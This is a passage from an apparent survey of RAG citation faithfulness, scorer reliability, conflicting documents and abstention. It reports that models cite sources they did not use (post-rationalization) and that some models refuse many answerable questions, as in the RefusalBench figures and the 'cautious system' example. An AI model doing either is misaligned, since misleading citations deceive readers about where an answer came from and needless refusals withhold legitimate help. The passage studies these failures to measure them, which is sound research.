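The documents missing from the citations do not contain the words of the answer, but this can't fully explain why models leave them out, because models had no trouble with the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ-M. In NeoQA, most models cited more of the evidence for time-span questions, where the answer appears in neither document, than for chains, where it appears in one. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that models favour a document containing the exact answer when choosing what to cite.

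On MuSiQue, models cited more of the evidence when the question's content had probably been in their training data. This counts against another possible cause of missing citations, that a model might omit the source for a fact it memorized in training, such as the capital of the Congo.

#### Combining several ways of citing

The same paper tests a remedy, Citention, that requires no retraining of the language model. For each document, Citention combines three kinds of score: how likely the model was to cite the document, the model's attention to it while answering, and how closely it matches the question and answer according to a search program. A small linear model fitted on training questions sets the weights of these scores.

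The attention score helped most with finding the document that contains the answer. The search score was better at finding the documents for earlier steps of a chain, because the question often shares words with them. Across six open models, combining the two scores improved on the models' own citations by at least 5% in relative terms, averaged over all datasets.

Some of that gain may come from Citention always returning a set number of documents for each question. This keeps it from stopping too early, which was one of the main faults of the models' own citations. A system in ordinary use would have to decide how many documents to cite. The larger Qwen3 models' own citations were already better, and neither attention nor search alone did as well.

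### Whether the automatic scorers are reliable

Most systems in use have no list of gold documents, so testers have to rely on an automatic judgement of support. ALCE compared its automatic judgements with those of human raters on 100 questions from each of two datasets, with encouraging results. The two agreed 85.1% of the time on citation recall and 77.6% of the time on the precision of single citations.

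Ding and colleagues published a broader audit in June 2026, comparing eight scorers with human judgements of whether the cited evidence supports a generated sentence. They report AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported sentence above a randomly chosen unsupported one. A perfect scorer gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. The table shows four of the scorers, including BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in the two texts, and MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against documents.

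| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but performed close to chance on LFQA, which has long answers. No scorer was near the best on every dataset, and none exceeded 0.62 on ExpertQA.

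The entailment model may have failed on LFQA because the cited passages are long, running to about 320 words. The same model did best on HAGRID, where the answers are also long but the cited passages are much shorter, so long answers alone do not explain the failure. Letting the model read twice as many tokens did not help.

The audit's results don't apply directly to ALCE, which uses a different entailment model. Two other models trained for this kind of judgement scored 0.72 and 0.85 on LFQA, so the drop to 0.53 is specific to one model rather than the whole approach. The audit also evaluates scorers sentence by sentence, so a scorer with many errors could still rank complete systems correctly if its errors affect all of them equally.

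Choosing a scorer by its results on other datasets did not work well either. Ding and colleagues picked the scorer with the best average on three datasets and used it on the fourth. The chosen scorer fell an average of 0.17 short of the best scorer for that dataset, while always using MiniCheck fell only 0.04 short.

Using a large language model as the judge avoided the worst failures but was not always best. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the first four datasets, but it cost about 100 times as much and gave no usable score for 15% of the items. In a separate test, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 items. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.83 between the two models but only about 0.47 between the models and the human labels. Two models that agree may therefore be making the same mistakes.

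Ding and colleagues recommend collecting human labels for a sample of the target dataset and choosing the scorer that agrees with them best. Tests with known gold documents can avoid this problem by comparing citations with the list of those documents, although the score can still be unfair if the list omits other documents that support the answer.

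## Whether the cited source produced the answer

If a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it can answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to confirm this. A citation is faithful only if the model used the cited source to produce the claim, so this one is correct but not faithful.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) separated the two properties and named this pattern post-rationalization. The table extends the paper's example. Document 1 names Berlin as the capital of Germany, document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife, and document 3 describes Bonn as the former capital of West Germany.

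| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model reads "Berlin" in document 1 and cites document 1. | The model remembers "Berlin" and cites document 1 because it agrees. |
| Incorrect | The model misreads document 3, answers "Bonn" and cites document 3. | The model remembers "Berlin" and cites document 2 because it mentions the city. |

Wallat and colleagues' formal definition requires a faithful citation to be correct as well, which would exclude the Bonn case. Treating faithfulness and correctness separately is still useful, because a reader who follows the Bonn citation goes straight to the passage that caused the mistake.

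In both correct cases, the model writes the same answer and cites the same document. Citation recall and precision are therefore the same in both, since they depend only on the claim and the cited text. To find out which case applies, a tester has to change the documents and see how the model responds.

### Deleting, editing and relabelling

Suppose a tester invents a lighthouse at a place called Velmora. Document 1 gives its opening date as 1931, and document 2, a distractor, describes a lighthouse elsewhere that opened in 1948. The model answers "1931" and cites document 1. The model can't have learned the date in training, because the lighthouse doesn't exist.

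The tester can delete document 1, change its date to 1934, or swap the labels so that the Velmora text becomes document 2. The table shows how three imaginary models would respond. The first takes the date from the text and cites the right document. The second has memorized the date, which would be possible if the lighthouse were real. The third takes the date from the text but always cites document 1.

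| Change | Reads and tracks the source | Remembers the date | Always cites document 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1931, cites 1 | 1931, cites 1 | 1931, cites 1 |
| Delete the Velmora document | No answer | 1931 | No answer |
| Change the date to 1934 | 1934, cites 1 | 1931, cites 1 | 1934, cites 1 |
| Swap the labels | 1931, cites 2 | 1931, cites 2 | 1931, cites 1 |

Swapping the labels reveals the model that always cites document 1, but not the model that remembers the date, because that model looks for a document that agrees with its answer and finds the right one under its new number. Deleting or editing the document reveals the model that remembers the date.

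Editing the cited document usually gives clearer evidence than deleting it. A model that first took its answer from the document may fall back on memory once the document is gone, so getting the same answer after deletion doesn't prove that the original answer came from memory. After an edit, the document and the model's memory give different values, so the new answer suggests which one the model used.

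However, the edit must change only one claim. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) updates that claim everywhere it appears in the passage and keeps the passage's title, label and unrelated content. The new value must be the same type as the old one, and the edited documents must support only the new answer.

### How often models answer from memory and still cite

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran the editing test on six open models from 2024, using 800 ASQA questions with five retrieved passages each. Whenever a number appeared in both the answer and the passages, they replaced it throughout the passages and asked again. They counted the claim as coming from the documents if the model gave the new number, and from memory if it repeated the old one. They discarded answers that gave neither number and most of those that gave both.

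| Model | Claims from memory (%) | Memory claims with a citation (%) | Document claims with a citation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5 | 44 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 94 | 98 |

The four larger models cited sources about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the documents. In one case, the edited passages dated the beginning of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. Qwen2.5 7B gave the real date, 1037, but still cited two of those passages. In another case, it answered that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967, the false date the edited passages contained, so its citation was faithful even though the answer was wrong.

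The rates depend heavily on the size of the edit. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was 4.6% when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, 8.2% with the usual shift of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% with a shift of 120 to 200 years. The test therefore partly measures whether a model rejects an implausible date, which is often sensible.

The original number can also leak through text that the test leaves unchanged. An early version changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read "2016" in the title of a passage on the 2016 Olympics. Correcting the titles and excluding questions that contained the number lowered the 7B model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

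The test can also miss answers from memory. Qwen2.5 7B could produce 220 of the original values without any documents, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of them. The documents can therefore override its memory when the two disagree. The original answers could have come from either source, because both gave the same value before the edit. The 8.2% is the share of claims for which the model kept the original value after the edit, and the share it originally answered from memory could be higher.

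Qwen2.5 14B sometimes flagged the edit. For a question about when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, but added that the dates looked wrong. In about a quarter of its cases, it gave both values and disputed the source. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the documents. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

#### Why a support check is not enough

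Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an entailment model could identify claims that a model had answered from memory. Its AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. They argue that this is because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That argument holds for ordinary documents but not here, because the entailment model was given edited passages that no longer contained the remembered value. A good checker should have rejected those claims, and even a simple search for the number would have identified most of them. The experiment mainly shows that the entailment model failed to detect wrong numbers.

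Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the documents gave a better signal, with an average AUROC of 0.79. But this signal mostly reflects whether a fact is in the model's memory, rather than whether the model used it to answer. At best, 45% of the flagged claims came from memory according to the editing test, so most flags would be false alarms.

### When two documents contain the same fact

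Deleting one document is misleading when another contains the same fact. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability 0.9 if it has document A or B, or both, and 0.1 if it has neither. Deleting only A or only B leaves the probability at 0.9, so a tester who stopped there would conclude that the model needs neither document. Deleting both lowers the probability to 0.1.

Another solution is to average a document's effect over different subsets of the other documents. With two documents, the average effect of A is

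½ × [(p(A and B) − p(B only)) + (p(A only) − p(neither))]

The table compares the two copies with a multi-hop question that needs one fact from each document.

| | A and B are copies | A and B are two steps of a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Both documents | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Drop when A alone is deleted | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average effect of A | 0.4 | 0.4 |

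Averaging gives both copies credit, which deleting one document at a time does not. But it gives a redundant document the same score as a necessary one. For multi-hop questions, testers should therefore check the results for each subset as well as the average.

#### Context attribution

Context attribution methods automate this kind of test. They give each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to a statement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, divide the documents into sentences, remove random sets of them, and measure how likely the model is to produce the same statement each time. They then fit a simple formula to the results:

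log(p ÷ (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the statement, b is a constant, and vⱼ is 1 if sentence j is present and 0 if not. The weight wⱼ is sentence j's score. The fitting method assumes that only a few sentences matter and sets most weights to zero, so it needs far fewer trials than there are subsets. One example with 98 sentences took 32 trials.

Trying every subset quickly becomes impractical, since 20 documents have more than a million subsets. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a source's contribution over every order in which the sources could be added. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses them as the standard for judging methods that need less computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that even sampling takes extra computation, because ContextCite has to run new trials for each answer.

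#### Copies in real documents

Long reports commonly repeat facts. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, checked questions from MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of long PDFs, and found that for 19.5% of the test questions, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the marked evidence. One report gives the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections in both a chart and a sentence on page 7, and does so again on page 34.

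The researchers then hid the evidence for questions whose facts appeared more than once. Each of four models had previously answered between 25 and 32 of these questions correctly. The table shows the percentage of those answers that stayed correct.

| Model | Marked evidence covered | All known copies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 86.2 | 31.0 |
| InternVL3 8B | 76.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8 | 53.1 |
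| Qwen3 4B, text only | 76.0 | 20.0 |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers covered only the marked evidence, but not when they covered every copy of the fact. A test that covered only the marked evidence would have wrongly suggested that these answers did not depend on the fact in the document. Some answers stayed correct in both tests because the value was still visible in a figure or logo.

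Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on the text model. When a fact had a copy, its marked passage received only about a third of the usual score, while all the copies together received roughly the full amount. This is the split in credit we would expect from the two-document example.

When several documents state the same fact, removing them all shows whether the answer depends on that fact, but not which document the model used. To find out, a tester could give the documents different values, such as 1934 in one and 1937 in another, and see which value the model repeats. But the documents would then conflict, and the model might choose between them differently than it did when they agreed.

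### Planting words in the wrong document

In 2024, Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model would change its citation even when the original evidence stayed in place. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model answered real Google queries, each with five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from its answer, usually two to four tokens long, added it to a different document, and asked the question again.

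When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalization is common, but acknowledge that they tested only one model and one dataset.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B with a control. When they planted four words in a passage that the model had not cited, the citation moved to that passage in 14.0% of cases on the same kind of Google queries, and in 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9% of cases on three other datasets. In the control, which had no planted words, the model never cited these passages for the same claim.

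In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there.

The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The model cited the altered document somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases, but this rate overstates the evidence for post-rationalization because the model had cited all of these documents before the planting. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the matching claim, the planted words accounted for an increase of 11 to 20 percentage points.

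A citation that moves this way shows that the model chooses citations partly by matching words. The answer may still not have come from memory, because the model may have read about Ledger in the right article and then cited the wrong one. Khan and Bhuyan add that the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. The 57% therefore doesn't measure how often Command R+ recalled answers from training, and it isn't comparable with the rates from the editing test.

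Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5 7B by rewarding correct answers. None cited sources significantly more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one dataset. Khan and Bhuyan could have missed a change of less than about 7 points. They also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they had in training.

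### What happens inside the model

Changing the documents shows what affects a citation, but not how the model produces one. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) looks for the components that lead Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to make a citation. It examines the model's attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and its MLP layers, which process each token separately.

Each question appeared once with a supporting document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a random distractor of the same structure. The researchers copied the output of one component from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. They then measured how much this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence:

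score = (patched run − distractor run) ÷ (supporting run − distractor run)

A score of 1 means that the copied output fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means that it had no effect.

The decision to cite depended on many components. An early MLP layer processed the name "Uganda" in the document, and later components used the match with "Uganda" in the question. Replacing the output of one attention head in layer 15 with its output from the distractor run removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but no single head could restore most of it. The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most important influences. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may decide whether to cite by matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

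The choice of distractors may have made name matching look more important than it is. A random distractor doesn't mention Uganda, so the name is one of the main differences between the two runs. A distractor about Uganda's largest lake would be a harder test, because the model would have to distinguish a document that answers the question from one that only names the right country.

#### Turning citations up and down

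van Dort and Heuss then made the important components stronger or weaker. Multiplying their output by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations on the simple questions, with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying the output of a stricter selection by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. But when they applied one setting to the whole dataset, strengthening the components increased both correct and unwanted citations. The intervention seems to control how readily the model cites more than how well it judges sources.

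Using the same components on 6,808 HotpotQA questions raised the share of responses citing exactly the right set of documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. With a slightly stronger setting, the number with both a correct answer and the right citations rose from 4 to 124, but almost all responses still failed on at least one of these. Some responses used phrases such as "from Document 1", which the scoring program did not count, so part of the gain may come from the model using the required format more often.

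The HotpotQA result suggests that the components also affect citations when there are several documents. However, the study tested only one model, and a larger model, or one trained specifically to cite, may work differently. The study also did not trace how the model produces its answers, so it can't show whether a particular citation was faithful.

### Provenance records in tool-using systems

Systems that use tools often keep a log of every search, calculation and image inspection, but the log doesn't show which result supports which sentence of the answer. *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a provenance record with each sentence. Each record identifies the tool call and the piece of evidence, and labels the sentence as a quotation, a summary or an inference.

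An automatic system checks whether the tool call took place, whether the evidence is genuine and whether it supports the sentence in the stated way. During reinforcement learning, one failed record reduces the whole answer's reward to zero. The model also gets a higher reward for citing a larger share of its tool calls, which discourages unnecessary calls.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL 8B on questions about images. With ordinary training on tool use, it answered 70.9% of the questions correctly and made 4,949 tool calls. With TRACER, it answered 78.2% correctly and made 3,486 calls. The records it wrote matched the reference records with an F1 of 90.5. Writing these records seems to help the model use its tools better, although the final version also had extra reinforcement learning.

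These records show that the cited source supports the answer, but not that the model used it to produce the answer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that checking a record "does not prove that the model internally used the evidence causally". The training examples are another reason for caution. The language model that wrote them was given the correct answer and the full tool log each time, so it was finding evidence for an answer it already had.

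They ran a deletion test on these examples, removing each piece of cited evidence and discarding the record if the answer and the record stayed the same. This is some evidence that the remaining examples depend on their sources, but the test doesn't apply to the answers the trained model later gives. It can also discard good evidence when another tool result contains the same fact.

In one example, an earlier version of the model uses a tool to read the text in a picture of motorcycles but never cites the result, and Yu and colleagues call the step redundant. The missing citation alone does not prove that the step was redundant, because the text could have helped the model choose its next search. A tester could check by changing the text the tool returned and seeing whether the next search or the answer changes.

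### Whether readers need to know

One objection is that readers need a source that lets them check an answer, not an account of how the model reached it. Buchmann and Gurevych take this view of citations, and in their benchmark a model should cite the relevant documents even if it could have stated the facts without them. People often do the same, for example when a doctor looks up a reference for something learned years ago. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused the model to produce it.

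The objection holds for a reader who opens the source and can judge it. If document 1 names Berlin as the capital, it confirms the answer whether or not the model used it. Requiring faithfulness could make citations less useful, because a model that answered from memory would have to leave out a document the reader could check.

Many readers won't open a cited source or can't easily judge it. Wallat and colleagues give legal and medical documents as examples. These readers may assume that the model consulted the document it cites, so an unfaithful citation misleads them. A model that answers first and then looks for support may also overlook a document that contradicts the answer, and a reader who checks only the cited source would not find out.

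Faithfulness matters more to the people who run a system, because their documents change. Suppose a company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14. A model that has memorized the old policy may keep answering "30 days" and citing the policy document. Every support check would have passed before the change, but an editing test could have revealed the problem in advance.

Context attribution also helps find the cause of a mistake. If a model misreads a document, a search for sources that support its answer may find nothing, but context attribution can still point to the passage the model misread, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues note. A reader checking a single answer usually only needs to know that the source supports it, but a developer who wants to know whether the system will follow its documents also has to test whether the model used the source.

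## Documents that disagree and questions without an answer

In most of the tests described so far, the set always includes the gold documents, and a careful reader can find the answer in them. Real searches sometimes return documents that conflict, or none that answer the question. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* reports that as many as 25% of unambiguous questions can bring back conflicting results from Google Search.

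When documents in the set conflict, a model has to judge which source is right or report that they disagree. The model should abstain, or decline to answer, when none of the documents contains the answer.

### Kinds of disagreement

Documents can give different answers for several reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. The table follows the categories defined in *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). The Michael Jordan example comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025).

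| Why the answers differ | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail only | The Titanic sailed on 10 April 1912, or in April 1912. | Answer directly. |
| Ambiguous question | Michael Jordan was born in 1963 (the basketball player) or 1956 (the professor). | Give both answers and explain which person each belongs to. |
| Outdated fact | Same-sex marriage is legal in 35, 37 or 38 countries. | Give the latest figure. Mentioning older ones is optional. |
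| Plain error | Season 5 of *Prison Break* came out on 4 April 2017 or 30 May 2017. | Give the correct date and ignore the wrong one. |
| Real disagreement | Fasting helps people with diabetes, or they should avoid it. | Summarize both sides neutrally. |

A model often needs details from elsewhere in the documents to tell these cases apart. In the *Prison Break* example, another passage gives 4 April as the start of the season and 30 May as the end, so the wrong date is when the last episode aired. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that these dates belonged to different events, such as the founding of a company division and the release of a first car. A benchmark that supplies only snippets can therefore create conflicts that the full documents would resolve.

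Cattan and colleagues built a benchmark of 458 questions, with an average of 9.2 search results per question. Two annotators independently labelled the type of conflict and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. They found only five cases of plain error, which suggests that such errors are uncommon among top search results. However, the questions came from datasets known to produce conflicts, so the counts don't show how common each type is in ordinary searches.

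A language model then judged whether each response suited the type of conflict. It agreed with people on 89 of 100 examples. The table shows the percentage of suitable responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on. In the middle column, Gemini first predicted the type of conflict and then answered. In the last column, the researchers told it the correct type.

| Type | Ordinary prompt | Type predicted first | Correct type supplied |
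|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Ambiguous or underspecified question | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated fact or plain error | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Real disagreement | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

With the ordinary prompt, the model handled real disagreements worst, often presenting only one side or clearly favouring one. Having the model first predict the type of conflict raised the overall score from 68.3% to 76.6%, and the whole gain came from questions with real disagreements. The score fell slightly when there was no conflict, perhaps because the model sometimes predicted one anyway. An ordinary accuracy score would not have shown the improvement, because a question with real disagreement has no single reference answer.

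Recognizing the type of conflict seems harder for these models than writing a suitable response. The best model identified the type correctly 65.3% of the time, while always guessing "no conflict" would have been correct 35% of the time. Giving the models the correct type raised their average score by 24 points, though part of that gain may have come from the label hinting at the style of response that the judge scored highly.

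A response can also mention a disagreement without explaining what it is. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) therefore has a language model list the pairs of answers that a response presents as conflicting, then compares them with the pairs that really conflict. Recall is the share of real conflicts that the response identifies, so a response that only warns that "sources disagree" would have a recall of zero. Precision is the share of the response's claimed conflicts that are real.

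### Ambiguity, false information and noise together

Wang and colleagues combine several of these problems in a dataset called RAMDocs (Retrieval with Ambiguity and Misinformation in Documents). In the Michael Jordan example, one document gives 1963, another gives 1956 and a third gives 1998, which is false. The model should answer 1963 and 1956 and leave out 1998.

RAMDocs has 500 ambiguous questions, each with one to three valid answers. Each valid answer has one to three supporting documents. Each question also comes with up to two documents that contain false information and up to two that are irrelevant or of poor quality. The documents with false information are retrieved documents in which the correct answer was replaced with a plausible wrong one. Each question has on average 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a valid answer.

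A response scores only if it contains every valid answer and no false one, so a single slip makes the whole response wrong.

The researchers compared the usual method of putting all the documents in one prompt with a debate between several copies of the model. Each copy reads one document and proposes an answer. An aggregator then summarizes the proposals, and the copies can revise their answers for up to three rounds. The figures are percentages of fully correct responses.

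| Model | No documents | One prompt | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8 | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.2 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

The debate helped all three models, but the best result was only about one in three. In separate tests on 200 questions with two valid answers each, Llama 3.3 70B did worse when one answer had more supporting documents than the other. With the ordinary prompt, accuracy fell by up to 8%, apparently because the model left out the answer with less support. Adding as many as three documents that supported the same false answer lowered accuracy by 46%.

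Poor reading may not fully explain these low scores. If one document gives the basketball player's birth year as 1963 and an altered copy of another gives 1998, a reader can tell that one is wrong but not necessarily which. The model may have to rely on memory or count the documents on each side. Counting would fail in the test with three false documents, because only one document supported each valid answer. The near-duplicates in *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* avoid this problem, because each comes with a sign that lets a reader reject it.

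The form of the conflicting evidence can also matter. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B received evidence both as text and as facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked entities. Its exact-match score fell from 76.3 to 52.4 when the text was in conflict, and to 7.6 when the graph facts were. F1 fell less in the text condition, from 86.0 to 76.2, so some answers that failed exact match were probably partly right.

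### Many misleading search results

*SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced 254 questions designed to bring up conflicting or unhelpful search results. One question was which company had most recently passed a market value of $1 trillion for the first time. The answer was Broadcom, which did so in December 2024, but a model that relies on matching words may answer Berkshire Hathaway, which passed that value in August 2024.

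In LongSeal, the many-document version, each question comes with one gold document and a selection from up to 50 hard negatives. The researchers collected some of these negatives from pages published before 2023 to include outdated information. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove documents from which a reader might infer the correct answer. The table shows percentage accuracy when the gold document comes first.

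| Model | 12 hard negatives | 20 hard negatives | 30 hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 32.7 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 10.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell almost to zero, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell by only about 3 points. Length may have contributed, as the average prompt grew from 27,600 to 70,100 tokens. The questions were also difficult without distractors. Given only the gold document, GPT-4.1 answered 48.0% correctly and o3-mini 56.7%. This difficulty was partly deliberate, because the researchers revised each question until several models repeatedly failed it.

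People found the questions hard too. Five researchers answered a sample of 50 questions, each using five web pages per question, one with the correct answer and four with conflicting or misleading information. The researchers averaged 50.4% correct, and the best scored 72.0%. Newer models do much better than those in the table. GPT-5 with web search answered 63.8% of the full set correctly, compared with 20.5% for GPT-4.1, although the questions were already public when GPT-5 was tested.

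Pham and colleagues also conclude that unhelpful search results harm accuracy more than conflicting ones do, but their figures give little support for this. Search lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by about 11 or 12 points in both cases, from 20.9% to 9.1% on questions with unhelpful results and from 23.6% to 12.5% on questions with conflicting results. The model scored lower on the first group with search, but it had also scored lower on that group without it.

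### The two abstention errors

A model that can abstain can make two opposite mistakes: answering without evidence and refusing with evidence. Each needs its own rate:

answering without evidence = unanswerable questions answered ÷ all unanswerable questions

refusing with evidence = answerable questions refused ÷ all answerable questions

Suppose two systems each receive 100 questions, of which 60 have a gold document and 40 do not. A response is correct if it gives the right answer to one of the 60 or declines to answer one of the 40.

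| | Bold system | Cautious system |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right answer | 54 | 28 |
| Answerable: wrong answer | 4 | 2 |
| Answerable: refused | 2 | 30 |
| Unanswerable: refused | 10 | 36 |
| Unanswerable: answered | 30 | 4 |
| **Accuracy** | **64%** | **64%** |
| **Answering without evidence** | **75%** | **10%** |
| **Refusing with evidence** | **3%** | **50%** |

The systems have the same accuracy, but the bold one invents answers to most of the unanswerable questions, and the cautious one refuses half of the questions it could have answered. Their equal accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. If 90 of the 100 were answerable and both systems behaved as before, the bold system would score about 84% and the cautious one 51%.

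Some benchmarks report coverage (the share of answerable questions a system attempts) and selective accuracy (the share of those attempts that are right). In the example, coverage is 97% for the bold system and 50% for the cautious one, while selective accuracy is 93% for both. Neither measure counts the 30 invented answers, so a tester still needs the error rate on unanswerable questions.

Real models can refuse too often, as the cautious system does. In *RefusalBench* (2025), GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Refusing correctly was harder with several documents. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy on the benchmark's simpler set, at 73.0%, but scored 36.1% on the multi-document set, where the best model reached only 47.4%.

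### Whether the documents could support an answer

To measure these errors, a tester has to know which questions are answerable. MuSiQue controls this by pairing questions with unanswerable versions, in which the evidence for one step has been removed. For ordinary search results, someone has to judge whether the text contains enough information to answer the question.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficient context without using a reference answer. A context is sufficient for a question if at least one answer is plausible given the information in it. The answer must be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, but it does not have to be true. A deployed system can therefore apply the test without knowing the correct answer.

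Context is insufficient if its information is inconclusive or contradictory. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. If the question itself is ambiguous, the context must give an answer for each reading. For the question "What sport does Mia play?", the context is sufficient if it describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball.

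Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition correctly to 93% of 115 human-labelled examples. Checking only whether the context contained the reference answer gave the correct label for 80.9%.

The results on MuSiQue raise doubts about how well this automatic labelling works for multi-hop questions. Gemini labelled 55.4% of the contexts insufficient, although the researchers used the answerable version of the dataset, which supplies the gold paragraphs for every question. They cut long contexts to 6,000 tokens, but raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference. Some of MuSiQue's questions may lack a necessary link, or Gemini may have missed evidence spread over several paragraphs. The 115 labelled examples included no MuSiQue questions, so we can't use the 93% to decide between these explanations.

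Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the documents often contain the answer. But when the documents didn't contain enough information to answer the question, models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining.

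They also gave correct answers to 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and others relied on a missing fact that the model supplied from memory. One question was who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context describes the video game and names Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

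A system that always abstained when the context was insufficient would lose these correct answers. The researchers instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence estimate and had the system abstain when the combined score was too low. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 2–10%, depending on the model. For Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, adding the label gave no improvement over the confidence estimate alone.

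### Unanswerable questions that need several documents

A benchmark builder can make an unanswerable question by asking about something that is not in the collection, but a model may recognize an unrelated topic or answer from memory. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, try to prevent both. Their questions, called CRUMQs, are on the same topics as the collection but depend on recent articles outside it. The pipeline has five steps:

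1. A language model extracts topics from the collection and from the requests that people have made of it.
2. A program gathers recent related articles from sources such as Google News and PubMed, aiming for material that is newer than the models' training data.
3. A language model writes questions from groups of two to six passages. If all the passages come from outside the collection, the question is fully unanswerable. If at least one comes from the collection and at least one does not, it is partly unanswerable.
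4. A search finds the ten most relevant passages in the collection, and a language model checks that they don't answer the question.
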